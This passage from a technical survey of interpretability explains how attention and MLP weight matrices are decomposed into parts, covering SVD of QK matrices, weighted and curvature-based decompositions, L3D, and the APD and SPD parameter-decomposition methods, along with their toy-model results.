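Researchers have assigned functions to individual QK directions within single heads, such as detecting the first token or separating names from verbs. Some of these labels rest on clear differences. For example, a direction in one IOI head averaged +3.52 on names and −4.44 on action words. Other labels have weaker support. One direction was said to favour the indirect object but did so in only 54 to 59% of cases. Attention patterns can also mislead about a direction's importance. In the later-year task, one direction attended most to the relevant year on 90.9% of prompts but still received a mask close to zero.

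### Why a singular vector might match a feature

None of this explains why training would put a meaningful signal along a singular vector. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) tries to explain this for QK matrices, using a toy model whose features can be seen directly.

In the simplest version, 20 features share a 10-dimensional space, and each token vector is a sum of some of them. The model must recover the features from the token vector, and an attention head must attend whenever one particular feature is present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's QK matrix had only one large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector lined up with the query feature, and the right singular vector with the key feature.

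They also proved a result about this case. Let x be the query feature, y the key feature, and Σ_X and Σ_Y the sums of the outer products of all query-side and all key-side features with themselves. The trained matrix then has rank one, with singular vectors proportional to

u = Σ_X⁻¹x and v = Σ_Y⁻¹y

If the features are isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors point exactly along the features. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from what the other features have in common. For two query features in a plane, 45 degrees apart, the formula gives a singular vector perpendicular to the second feature and 45 degrees away from the first. This vector is still a good detector for the first feature, because the second has no component along it.

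The proof defines the target attention by a rank-one matrix with these same vectors and shows that training recovers it, so much of the result follows from the set-up. The experiments with several pairs are more surprising, because singular vectors are perpendicular and can match several features only if those features are perpendicular too. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head needed 20 pairs of features, those features moved until they were nearly perpendicular to the others, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. Franco and colleagues think this happens because perpendicular features interfere less when the model reconstructs its input.

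There are several conditions under which alignment should weaken or fail:

- The features are far from isotropic. With frozen features as uneven as those Franco and colleagues estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity still stayed above 0.75, but a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees.
- The head uses more feature pairs than it has dimensions. In the toy model, some features then shared a singular vector, although most singular vectors still aligned.
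- Several pairs matter equally. The experiments gave each pair a different target strength. Equal strengths would probably produce nearly equal singular values, and SVD can't settle on particular axes among those.
- One feature should attend equally to two others. The same algebra then gives a singular vector for the two combined.

The features of real models aren't known in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment rather than alignment itself. A head's attention score for a query r and a key s is a sum of one term per singular direction, σₖ(r · uₖ)(vₖ · s). If the head attends because of one or two features that align with singular vectors, only a few terms should be large. They subtracted the average score of the other tokens, which affects every term, and examined the IOI heads of Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved copies from throughout its training.

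The terms became sparser during training. By the end, one to four directions typically accounted for the extra attention on a token, and the counts were similarly low for most heads in GPT-2 small. These counts can make the method look better than it is, because they measure only how few terms add up to the total, and large positive and negative terms may cancel. A separate measure of sparsity that includes the size of every term also showed the terms becoming sparser in Pythia. The largest terms often came from directions with the smallest singular values.

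### Heads as gated channels

The newest of these papers, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to larger and more recent models. It describes a head as a channel with gates. For one token to pass information to another, the receiving token must match a query direction, and the sending token must match both the key direction with the same index and a read direction of the OV matrix. If any of these matches is missing, little information passes.

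They used this to ask which words act as sources. They scored 800 words by how much each one changed a model's answers to 150 questions, then compared these scores with how strongly each word's vector aligned with each head's top three directions. Informative words, such as the names of famous people, aligned more with the key and OV read directions, which a source would need to match.

A language model also labeled the top three singular vectors of each of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head of layer 11, the second query direction responded to words about festivals, and the matching key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. When the text mentioned Halloween and then a pumpkin, the head attended from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween". Setting the singular value for this pair of directions to zero weakened this attention.

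Many directions had labels that scored close to the maximum, and many others scored zero. Cho and colleagues point out that automatic labelling also produces plausible explanations for random directions, so high scores can't show that a direction is meaningful. They rely instead on the deletion experiments, for which the main text presents a single illustrated case.

The design has two other limitations. Results from the inhibition heads and from Pythia suggest that the three strongest directions may not be the ones that matter. The formula that Cho and colleagues decompose leaves out the rotation Llama models use to encode position, so the QK directions describe a Llama head exactly only when a token attends to itself.

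### Whether another split would do as well

If deleting a singular direction changes the output, that direction matters, but any other exact split of the head would also contain parts that matter. It is better evidence that the axes are not arbitrary when one direction out of 64 carries most of the signal between two heads, because randomly mixing the directions would spread the signal over many of them.

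Merullo and colleagues provide a rough comparison between directions taken from the weights and a vector trained for the task. They took pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences and copied the activity along the inhibition directions from one sentence into the other. On average this removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, and it switched the answer in 35% of cases. Makelov and colleagues (2024) had trained a single vector on the task by gradient descent, which removed 111.5% of the preference (more than 100% means that the preference reversed) and switched 45.1% of answers. The directions from the weights weren't the best available for the task, but it is impressive that they came so close to a vector trained for it.

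As a control, Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, which produces a different matrix. The sparsity disappeared, so a few large singular values can't cause it by themselves. The control doesn't compare SVD with another way of splitting the head's actual matrix, such as one whose directions aren't perpendicular.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since their masks can only scale fixed singular vectors, not rotate them. Their method would make it fairly easy to compare singular value decomposition directly with another exact way of splitting the same matrices. One could learn masks for both splits with the same objective and count how many parts each needs to reach the same KL divergence.

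## Weighting the factorisation by the data and by later layers

Plain SVD doesn't account for whether the inputs that a matrix stretches most ever occur, or whether later layers respond to the resulting outputs. One remedy is to change how SVD measures size, so that a direction counts for more if it is common in the data or if later layers are sensitive to it.

The matrix W with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 10 and 1, so plain SVD ranks the first direction above the second. If the first input has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the second a standard deviation of 1, the outputs have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and the second direction carries ten times as much signal. If the next layer then multiplies the first output by 100 and leaves the second unchanged, the two signals have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the first direction ranks first again, even though W is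 the same in all three cases.

### Small singular values in trained models

The same thing could happen in a real network if some weak singular directions carry important signals. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such directions in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They needed a baseline for what a matrix looks like before it has learned anything, and took it from random matrix theory. If the entries of a large m × n matrix (m ≤ n) are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values fall between

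σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n)).

This is the range of the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, it runs from 0.5σ√n to 1.5σ√n. A singular value below the lower limit is as much a sign of training as one above the upper limit. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so a small singular value is not a sign of training.

The query, key and value matrices had many values above the range, while those of the attention-output matrices were mostly inside it. In Pythia's up and down matrices, and in BERT's up matrix, some values were above the range and others below it.

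Staats and colleagues then compared each matrix's read directions with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of its input activations (the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary independently). For each read direction, they measured the cosine similarity with the closest eigenvector. In a BERT up matrix, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was considerably lower for those in between. The closest of 768 random directions would have an overlap of only a little over 0.1. In Pythia, the overlap appeared within the first 1,000 training steps for large singular values, but late in training for small ones in the MLP matrices.

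The overlap shows that weak directions are related to the data, but not that strong signals pass through them, because a read direction that matches an axis along which the activations hardly vary scores just as high as one that matches the main axis. The removal tests are more informative. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most for every type. But in Pythia's up and down matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle.

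Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, made the smallest singular values matter more. When the researchers removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it on yes/no questions, accuracy hardly changed. When they removed the same tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, published at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth. Earlier studies may have disagreed about whether small singular values matter because some removed them before fine-tuning and others after. Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning these values could undo a model's alignment training, but they didn't test this.

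These tests keep the singular directions and check only their ranking. If inputs and later layers affect how much a direction matters, it makes sense to use them to choose the directions too.

### The weighted decomposition

Suppose we replace W with an approximation W′, and let D = W − W′. On an input x, the output changes by Dx. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the data, which is the covariance matrix if the inputs average to zero. The mean squared change in the output is then

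‖D C^½‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. Errors along directions in which the inputs vary a lot now count for more.

Later layers come in through a second matrix, G, which describes how sensitive the loss is to the output of W. If a small change e in the output raises the loss by about ½eᵀGe, the average rise from using W′ is about

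½‖G^½ D C^½‖².

By Eckart and Young's theorem, the best approximation of each rank comes from the ordinary SVD of the weighted matrix

G^½ W C^½ = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Undoing the weights gives parts of W itself:

W = s₁(G^−½a₁)(C^−½b₁)ᵀ + s₂(G^−½a₂)(C^−½b₂)ᵀ + …

The read directions are now C^−½bᵢ and the write directions are G^−½aᵢ. The responses of different parts to the data are uncorrelated (again if the inputs average to zero), and the loss, to this approximation, has no interaction between what different parts write. Neither set of directions has to be perpendicular in the usual sense. Ablating part i raises the average loss by about ½sᵢ², and ablating several parts raises it by the sum of their individual increases. In the opening example, the weighted matrix has 100 × 10 × 0.01 = 10 and 1 on its diagonal.

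The weighting can also determine a split where plain SVD does not, as with the two-by-two identity matrix. Suppose each input is a multiple p of (1, 0) plus an independent multiple q of (1, 1), where p and q both have mean zero and variance 1. The identity then outputs (p + q, q). Suppose also that the later layers use only two quantities, twice the difference between the outputs (2p) and the second output (q), and that the loss is equally sensitive to both. The weighted SVD splits the identity into a part with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0), which carries p, and a part with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1), which carries q. Their strengths are 2 and 1. Plain SVD cannot produce this skewed split, which here matches what the network computes.

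But the weighting can't produce more parts than the SVD of W, because multiplying W by other matrices never raises its rank. The first weight matrix of the five-feature toy network still has at most two parts, whatever C and G are. If some inputs never occur, or the loss ignores some outputs, C or G has no inverse. We can then invert it only on the remaining directions, and the parts add up to only the portion of W that is in use.

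The formula also rests on approximations. G describes the effect of small changes, so it may be inaccurate when ablation removes a large signal, and gradients can be misleading near the point where a ReLU switches on or off. The formula also multiplies an average for the inputs by a separate average for the sensitivity, which ignores whether both are high on the same inputs. Suppose a direction is active on half of the inputs, and the later layers respond to it only on the other half. Both averages are substantial, so the formula predicts that ablating the direction would have a large effect, when it would change nothing.

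### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, applied both weights to the activations between layers, which corresponds to setting W to the identity in the formula above. Their method (LIB) first finds the principal components of the activations, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance. It then computes the gradient of each of the next layer's features along these directions, stacks the gradients for all inputs into one tall matrix, and applies SVD to it. The right singular vectors become the new axes, and the singular values set their scale. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, so G measures sensitivity in the next layer's features rather than in the loss.

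They compared LIB with principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the activations. In small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the middle layer had about 14 PCA directions that appeared irrelevant to the output, counted over five training runs, and only three such LIB directions. LIB was therefore better at discarding activity that later layers did not use. But the natural features in this task are waves of particular frequencies, and LIB isolated single frequencies clearly better than PCA in only one of the five runs.

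The results were better for small MLPs trained to classify images. LIB put the distinction between animals and vehicles almost entirely into one direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is expected because the edit gives the network part of the answer, but it shows that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

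LIB did little better than PCA on GPT-2 small. The first four LIB directions that Bushnaq and colleagues examined tracked position in the text, and most of a random sample of the others were hard to interpret. PCA directions looked similar. With either method, the researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the interactions between features in adjacent layers before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB allowed slightly more deletions in some layers, but the remaining interactions were still too dense to follow.

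The LIB paper suggests that the method failed because it allows no more features than dimensions, while language models use superposition to represent more. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately from the method's other assumptions. LIB also uses the same axes for every input and relies on gradients, and either could have caused problems in a language model.

### Splitting weights by loss curvature

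Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, applied both weightings to the matrices themselves. Curvature here means how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. They wanted to know whether a model stores text it has memorised word for word in different weight directions from its more general abilities.

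For the MLP matrices of OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data, C was estimated from the activations and G from the gradients of the loss over about 20 million tokens. K-FAC, an established method for estimating curvature, combines two such averages and, like the weighted formula, assumes that inputs and sensitivities are unrelated.

They didn't take the SVD of the weighted matrix, however. They found the eigenvectors vⱼ of C and uᵢ of G separately and wrote W as a sum over every pair:

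W = Σᵢⱼ kᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where kᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

A matrix of 768 by 3,072 would have about 2.4 million of these rank-one parts, far more than its rank. But having so many parts doesn't help much with superposition, because they share a small set of perpendicular read directions and a small set of perpendicular write directions. There are as many parts as entries in the matrix, and their sum is the same matrix written in rotated coordinates.

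The estimated curvature of a pair is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues that go with uᵢ and vⱼ. Merullo and colleagues kept the pairs with the highest curvature, up to a set share of the total, and deleted the rest. Under the quadratic approximation, deleting a pair raises the loss by ½kᵢⱼ²λᵢμⱼ, where kᵢⱼ is how much of the pair W contains. Their ranking leaves out kᵢⱼ, so it measures how sensitive the network is to a change of fixed size in the pair's direction.

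Earlier work had linked memorised examples to high curvature, yet this edit removes the directions with low curvature. Merullo and colleagues propose that each memorised passage depends on its own high-curvature directions, which few other inputs use, so the curvature of these directions is low when averaged over the data. Shared mechanisms have moderate curvature on many inputs, so they stand out in the average. At layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, activations along the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature were 23% stronger for memorised text than for ordinary text. Along the tenth with the highest curvature, they were 26% stronger for ordinary text.

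The researchers then edited the model and tested whether it still recited historical quotations and passages from its training data. They compared their edit with one that deletes the weakest singular directions and with BalancedSubnet, a method that trains a mask on examples of the text to be forgotten.

| Edit to the 7B model | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
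|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Plain SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| Curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |

The curvature edit clearly generalises better than BalancedSubnet to quotations, which neither method had seen. Its advantage over plain SVD here is only 1.4 points, or about seven of 512 quotations, and plain SVD did slightly better on the other two measures. The gap was larger in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit, at similar perplexity. In an image classifier that had memorised deliberately wrong labels, both edits reduced recall of those labels to 3.5%, but the curvature edit recovered the right label more often (66.5% against 58.9%).

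Weighting by curvature seems to help, though less in the largest model tested. The comparison doesn't test the parts alone, because the researchers tuned each edit separately and edited different layers. They also used memorised text to choose the layers, although finding the directions doesn't require knowing which text is memorised.

The curvature edit affected some abilities much more than others. The 7B model kept 95 to 106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning and 93 to 99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74 to 86% on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while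 accuracy in naming a country's largest city hardly changed.

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why arithmetic depends on low-curvature directions. The model may have memorised sums, or it may compute them with precise mechanisms that it seldom uses on ordinary text. Curvature averaged over all text can't distinguish between these explanations.

This is a general problem with ranking parts by an average. Removing a part that raises the loss by 5 on only one input in 10,000 raises the average loss by 0.0005, half as much as removing a part that raises it by 0.001 on every input. Someone compressing the network might reasonably drop the first part, but someone trying to explain the network's behaviour on that one input would need it.

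### Working with one input at a time

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) avoids this problem by decomposing a separate gradient for each input. Its method, L3D, measures how far the network's output on an input is from a reference output, produced by running the network on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient of this distance with respect to all the weights, which shows how a small change in each weight would move the output towards or away from the reference.

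L3D learns a set of directions in the space of all the weights. It trains them to minimise the error in approximating each input's gradient as a weighted sum of a few directions. Each direction can include weights from several layers, so it can describe a whole path through the network. L3D keeps each direction low-rank to make training practical. Different inputs can use different directions, so the number of directions doesn't depend on the rank of any matrix.

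Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on the same kind of five-feature toy network and asked for five rank-one directions. Each direction covered the encoding and decoding of one feature, and its encoding half was almost exactly parallel to that feature's column in the original matrix. No weighted SVD could separate five parts in that matrix. But the researchers chose the number five, so the experiment shows that L3D can find the right parts when the number of parts is set correctly in advance.

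The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%, which the researchers attribute to interference when several features are active at once. They expected less interference in higher dimensions, and the error was lower in their next toy network, which had more dimensions. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the matching feature, and moving them far enough switched it off. They warn that switching off a computation is harder in networks with a more complicated loss, where a gradient at the current weights poorly predicts the effect of large changes. They also applied L3D to a real transformer and an image network, but call those results preliminary.

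Unlike the parts produced by any form of SVD, L3D's directions don't have to add up to the original network. This is because L3D reconstructs gradients rather than the weights themselves, as Christensen and Smith (2025) point out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. One can change the weights slightly along a direction and observe the effect, but the direction isn't guaranteed to be a part of the network that one could remove.

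*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, ICLR 2026) moves further from the weights. Its method, CODEC, measures how much each hidden neuron contributes to the network's output and trains a sparse autoencoder to describe these contributions as combinations of a few recurring patterns. A highly active neuron with no influence on the output would contribute nothing, but a method based only on activations would still count it.

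In image classifiers, the contributions became sparser and spread over more dimensions in later layers. Melander and colleagues also used the patterns to control the network's output and to show which components of an image combined to produce it. In models of the retina, the method identified groups of model neurons that act together. A CODEC pattern is a group of neurons with their effects on the output, so it doesn't show which part of a weight matrix produced those effects.

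## Defining parts by what can be removed

Removal-based decomposition defines a mechanism as a piece of the weights that is necessary on some inputs and can be removed on the rest. L3D and CODEC both take the network's output into account, but neither produces parts that can be removed from the weights.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one vector in the space of all the network's weights. When an input requires the fact, changing the weights along this vector changes the output. On all other inputs, deleting the vector leaves the output unchanged.

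This definition concerns what the network does, whereas a strong singular direction may have no effect on the task. It doesn't depend on whether people can interpret the part, so it could pick out a mechanism for a concept that nobody has named. It also gives a reason to reject arbitrary groupings. A single part for "cat or car" would bring in the car weights whenever a cat appeared, so two parts would be simpler, unless the network handles cats and cars with the same weights.

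The parts must also add up to the original weights, which limits how finely one can divide them. A transcoder, a trained substitute for one of the network's layers, has no such limit, so if a layer applies a single linear map, a larger transcoder can always describe it with more features, each active on fewer inputs. Braun and colleagues argue that the number of weight parts can't grow this way, because extra parts would make the sum wrong. In the identity-matrix experiment, the surplus subcomponents shrank to almost nothing, which supports their argument in one small case.

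Whether a part can be removed depends on which inputs you test, so the same weights could have different parts on different data. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use this to look only for the parts that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt, and leave all other data to one large catch-all part.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

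In January 2025, Braun and colleagues turned the definition into a training procedure called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It splits θ, the list of all the network's weights, into parameter components P₁ to P_C, each with an entry for every weight. Training pushes the components towards three properties: they add up to θ, the network needs few of them on any one input, and each is simple.

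For the first property, APD penalises the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components. This is a stricter requirement than matching the network's behaviour, because two networks with different weights can behave identically.

For the second, APD has to know which components matter on a given input. An exact test would rerun the network for every combination of removals, and 100 components have about 10³⁰ combinations. APD uses gradients to make an estimate instead:

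A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x) · P_c)² )

Here ∇f_o(x) is the gradient of output o with respect to all the weights. Its dot product with P_c estimates how much removing the component would change that output. The attribution A_c(x) is the typical size of this change across the outputs.

APD then keeps the k components with the highest attributions, sums them, and runs the network with only those weights. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original. In practice, APD picks the highest attributions across a batch of inputs, so k is the average number per input, and some inputs can use more components than others.

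To keep components simple, APD penalises the sum of the singular values of each active component's matrices, with each value raised to a power p below 1. If p is ½, a matrix with a single singular value of 4 has a penalty of 2, while a matrix with two singular values of 2 has a penalty of about 2.8. The penalty therefore favours low-rank components. APD uses SVD only to measure how complicated each component is, not to define the components.

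Braun and colleagues derive the second and third properties from the idea that the best account of a network is the shortest. In their scheme, an active component takes log₂C bits to identify, where C is the number of components, plus α bits per rank to describe. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two active rank-one components take 36 bits, while a single rank-two component that merges them takes 26. If an input needs only one of the two, the merged component still takes 26 bits, while the separate one takes 18. Merging therefore saves 10 bits when both are needed and adds 8 when only one is, so it shortens the average description if inputs that need both are more than 0.8 times as common as inputs that need only one.

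The researcher chooses the number α, and a larger α gives more and smaller parts, so what counts as one mechanism depends partly on that choice. A commenter on the forum post that announced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) questioned the penalty for each unit of rank. The commenter's intuition was that keeping the record of active components short shouldn't constrain the components themselves, because someone who receives the record has no use for a separate number for each rank. This seems a fair objection to the derivation, though one can still prefer low-rank parts because they are easier to study.

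The same group's next paper, on Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), describes three faults in APD. The first is that APD uses too much memory. Every component is as large as the network, so 100 components take up as much memory as 100 copies of the network.

The second fault is that APD is sensitive to its settings, especially k, which should match the number of mechanisms the network uses per input. Nobody knows that number in advance for a real network. Braun and colleagues had already seen this problem in a toy network that computes 100 functions, whose inputs had one active feature on average. When k was 1.28, APD spread the computation for some features over several components. When they lowered k to 1, more components handled two features each.

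The third fault is that gradients often predict the effect of removing a part poorly. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives +3 from one part and −4 from another. The total is −1, so the neuron is off and small changes to the weights have no effect. Both parts get an attribution of zero, yet removing the second would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 3.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

SPD, which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, addresses all three faults. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

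W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the rank of W. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, so for a 3,072 by 768 matrix it has 3,840 numbers instead of the full matrix's roughly 2.4 million. SPD doesn't need a simplicity penalty because every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to one matrix. However, it splits a mechanism that has a higher rank or spans several layers into several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

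Each subcomponent has a causal importance g on each input, between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the whole subcomponent must stay. If g is 0.6, one can remove up to 40% of it, and if g is 0, any amount. Measuring g directly would again take too many runs, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict g. The network's only input is v · a, which measures how well the activation vector a matches the subcomponent's read direction v. The network has 16 hidden neurons in most of the experiments. SPD clips its output to the range from 0 to 1.

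SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

The number r is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, afresh for each subcomponent and input. If g is 0.6 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With g at 0.6 the mask can fall anywhere from 0.6 to 1. With g at 1 it is always 1, and with g at 0 it can take any value from 0 to 1. The masked matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ

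Training minimises a weighted sum of three kinds of loss:

- Faithfulness: (1/N) Σ (W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ)², where the outer sum runs over every entry of every matrix and N is the number of weights. It is zero when the subcomponents add up to the original matrices.
- Reconstruction: D(f(x | W′), f(x | W)), the distance between the masked network's output and the original's. D is the mean squared error in the toy networks and would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence in a language model. A second version masks one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
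- Minimality: Σ gᵖ, summed over all subcomponents, with p greater than 0.

Without the minimality loss, the predictors could set every g to 1, and nothing would be removed. The loss penalizes large values of g, so a subcomponent should keep a high g only where removing it would damage the output.

The minimality loss penalises g, not the lengths of u and v. APD's simplicity penalty applied to the components' size, and it shrank them to 89–94% of the correct length in the superposition toy networks, while SPD's subcomponents were within about 3% of the correct length. Penalising g also discourages needless splitting. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent in two, both halves are still necessary, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2. In a sparse autoencoder with a squared penalty on activity, by contrast, replacing one feature of strength 1 with two of strength ½ would cut the penalty from 1 to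 ½.

SPD trains the subcomponents and the importance predictors at the same time. If the minimality loss lowers a subcomponent's g and the output changes as a result, training can either raise g again or rotate u and v so that removing the subcomponent changes the output less. The effect of removal therefore shapes the subcomponents themselves, whereas the masks that Ahmad and colleagues learned for GPT-2 left the singular directions unchanged.

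Defining parts by what can be removed can settle a choice that SVD leaves open, such as how to split the two-by-two identity matrix. Suppose half of the inputs are multiples of (1, 0), the other half are multiples of (1, 1), and later layers use the whole output. If the matrix is split into horizontal and vertical parts, multiples of (1, 0) need one part and multiples of (1, 1) need both, an average of 1.5 parts per input. A skewed split instead has one part with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). The first part returns (1, 0) unchanged and gives zero on (1, 1), while the second gives zero on (1, 0) and returns (1, 1) unchanged. The minimality loss is lower for this split because every input needs only one part.

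SPD also trains more smoothly than APD. APD sends a training signal only to the k components it has selected, and the selection can change abruptly. In SPD, even a subcomponent with g = 0 is nearly always partly switched on, so training can correct it.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the predictors. Each one receives only a measure of how well the input matches its subcomponent's read direction, but determining whether the subcomponent matters may require information from later layers. If the same match matters on some inputs and not on others, the predictor outputs the same g for both and has to keep it high. SPD would then report more active parts than the network needs. The paper suggests giving the predictors information from elsewhere in the network, which wouldn't change the definition of importance.

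### Why any combination must be removable

The random masks enforce the rule that the masked network should give the original output for every possible choice of the numbers r, across all subcomponents and matrices at once. One should therefore be able to remove the unimportant parts wholly or partly, in any combination. Removing all of them completely and checking the output once would be simpler, but some bad decompositions pass this weaker test.

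Two parts can cancel on some input, with one adding 3 to an output and the other subtracting 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test, even though removing either one alone shifts the output by 3. With random masks, the pair contributes 3m₁ − 3m₂, which has an average squared error of 1.5 if both importances are zero. Training can remove this error by giving both parts an importance of 1, which adds 2 to the minimality loss, or by finding different parts that don't cancel. For instance, if both parts are in one matrix and read the same direction, they sum to zero, and training can shrink both to zero.

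Braun and colleagues describe a larger version of the same trick. It uses a set of specialist networks, each of which does one of the original network's tasks by an unrelated method. Each specialist's weights form one component, and a filler component equals the original weights minus the sum of all the specialists' weights. The components add up exactly to the original network, and on any input a single specialist gives the right answer. This decomposition would pass the weaker test but reveal nothing about how the original network works. It would fail with random masks, because they restore arbitrary fractions of the filler and the other specialists, which would ruin the output.

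Redundant parts are harder to handle. Suppose two parts in different layers each add 1 to a signal, and a later step limits the signal to 1. The output is 1 if either part is present and 0 if neither is. The two parts can't both have an importance of 0, because half the time their masks would add up to less than 1. If one part has an importance of 1 and the other has 0, the output is always right, but nothing determines which part should get the 1. An importance of ½ for each also works, since the masks then add up to at least 1.

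Which of these solutions has the lower minimality loss depends on the exponent p. Choosing one part gives a loss of 1 for any p. Sharing gives the same loss when p = 1, a lower one (½) when p = 2, and a higher one (about 1.4) when p = ½. Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 2 for most of their toy networks and expected many other values to give similar results there. That is plausible for networks without redundant parts, but in networks that have them, the importances partly reflect the choice of p.

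An importance of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the output depends on that part alone. In the example, deleting the part with importance 1 leaves the output at 1, because the other part still produces it. The SPD paper notes that a subcomponent can likewise be causally important even though deleting it doesn't change the output, if the network compensates for the loss (self-repair). This probably matters in language models, since Millidge and Black rarely changed GPT-2's text by deleting a single singular direction.

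SPD cannot test every combination, so it draws one random set of masks per training step. This is enough to detect a pair of parts that cancel each other, because almost every draw disrupts the cancellation. But if the output fails only when ten unimportant parts all fall below half strength, only about one random draw in a thousand produces the failure. Adversarial ablation, a later addition, searches for such combinations.

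### Tests on networks that compute more functions than they have neurons

Braun and colleagues designed a toy network to test whether their method could separate computations that share neurons. The network receives 100 features, each nonzero 1% of the time, and should return x + ReLU(x) for each one. Fixed random vectors map the features into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and a single MLP layer with 50 neurons has to compute the ReLU terms. If each neuron handled only one function, half of the functions would not be computed. The trained network does better by using several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions, which they call compressed computation.

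They also built a version with the 50 neurons divided between two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues added one with 102 features and 51 neurons in three layers. These versions test whether a method can identify a computation spread across layers.

| MLP layers | Neurons | Features | Subcomponents available | Parts found in up matrices | Parts found in down matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100, one per feature | 50, active together |
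| 2 | 25 + 25 | 100 | 400 | 100, one per feature | 50, active together |
| 3 | 17 + 17 + 17 | 102 | 500 | 102, one per feature | 51, active together |

To check the parts found in the up matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated how much each neuron contributes to each function. They multiplied how strongly the neuron reads the function's input feature by how strongly it writes to the function's output. They then repeated the calculation using only the matching subcomponent instead of the whole up matrix. In the one-layer and three-layer networks, the two sets of values agreed closely for every feature. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' values were slightly too large, and the researchers don't know why. They show the agreement in plots but don't give a number that summarizes it. When only one feature was active in the one-layer network's input, only that feature's subcomponent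 of the up matrix had high importance.

The number of parts in the one-layer network is limited evidence, because the researchers supplied exactly 100 subcomponents. The networks with two and three layers provide stronger evidence, since SPD had 400 or 500 subcomponents available and used about one per feature. But the results for those two networks varied with the random starting point, and grouping subcomponents from different layers required knowing the correct answer.

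APD also found a component for each function in the one-layer network. Braun and colleagues tested the components by removing a random half of them at a time. The output usually changed little unless the removed half included the components for the active features, in which case the error was much larger. But some components also helped compute a second feature, and more often in the two-layer network. APD didn't work on three layers because it was so sensitive to its settings.

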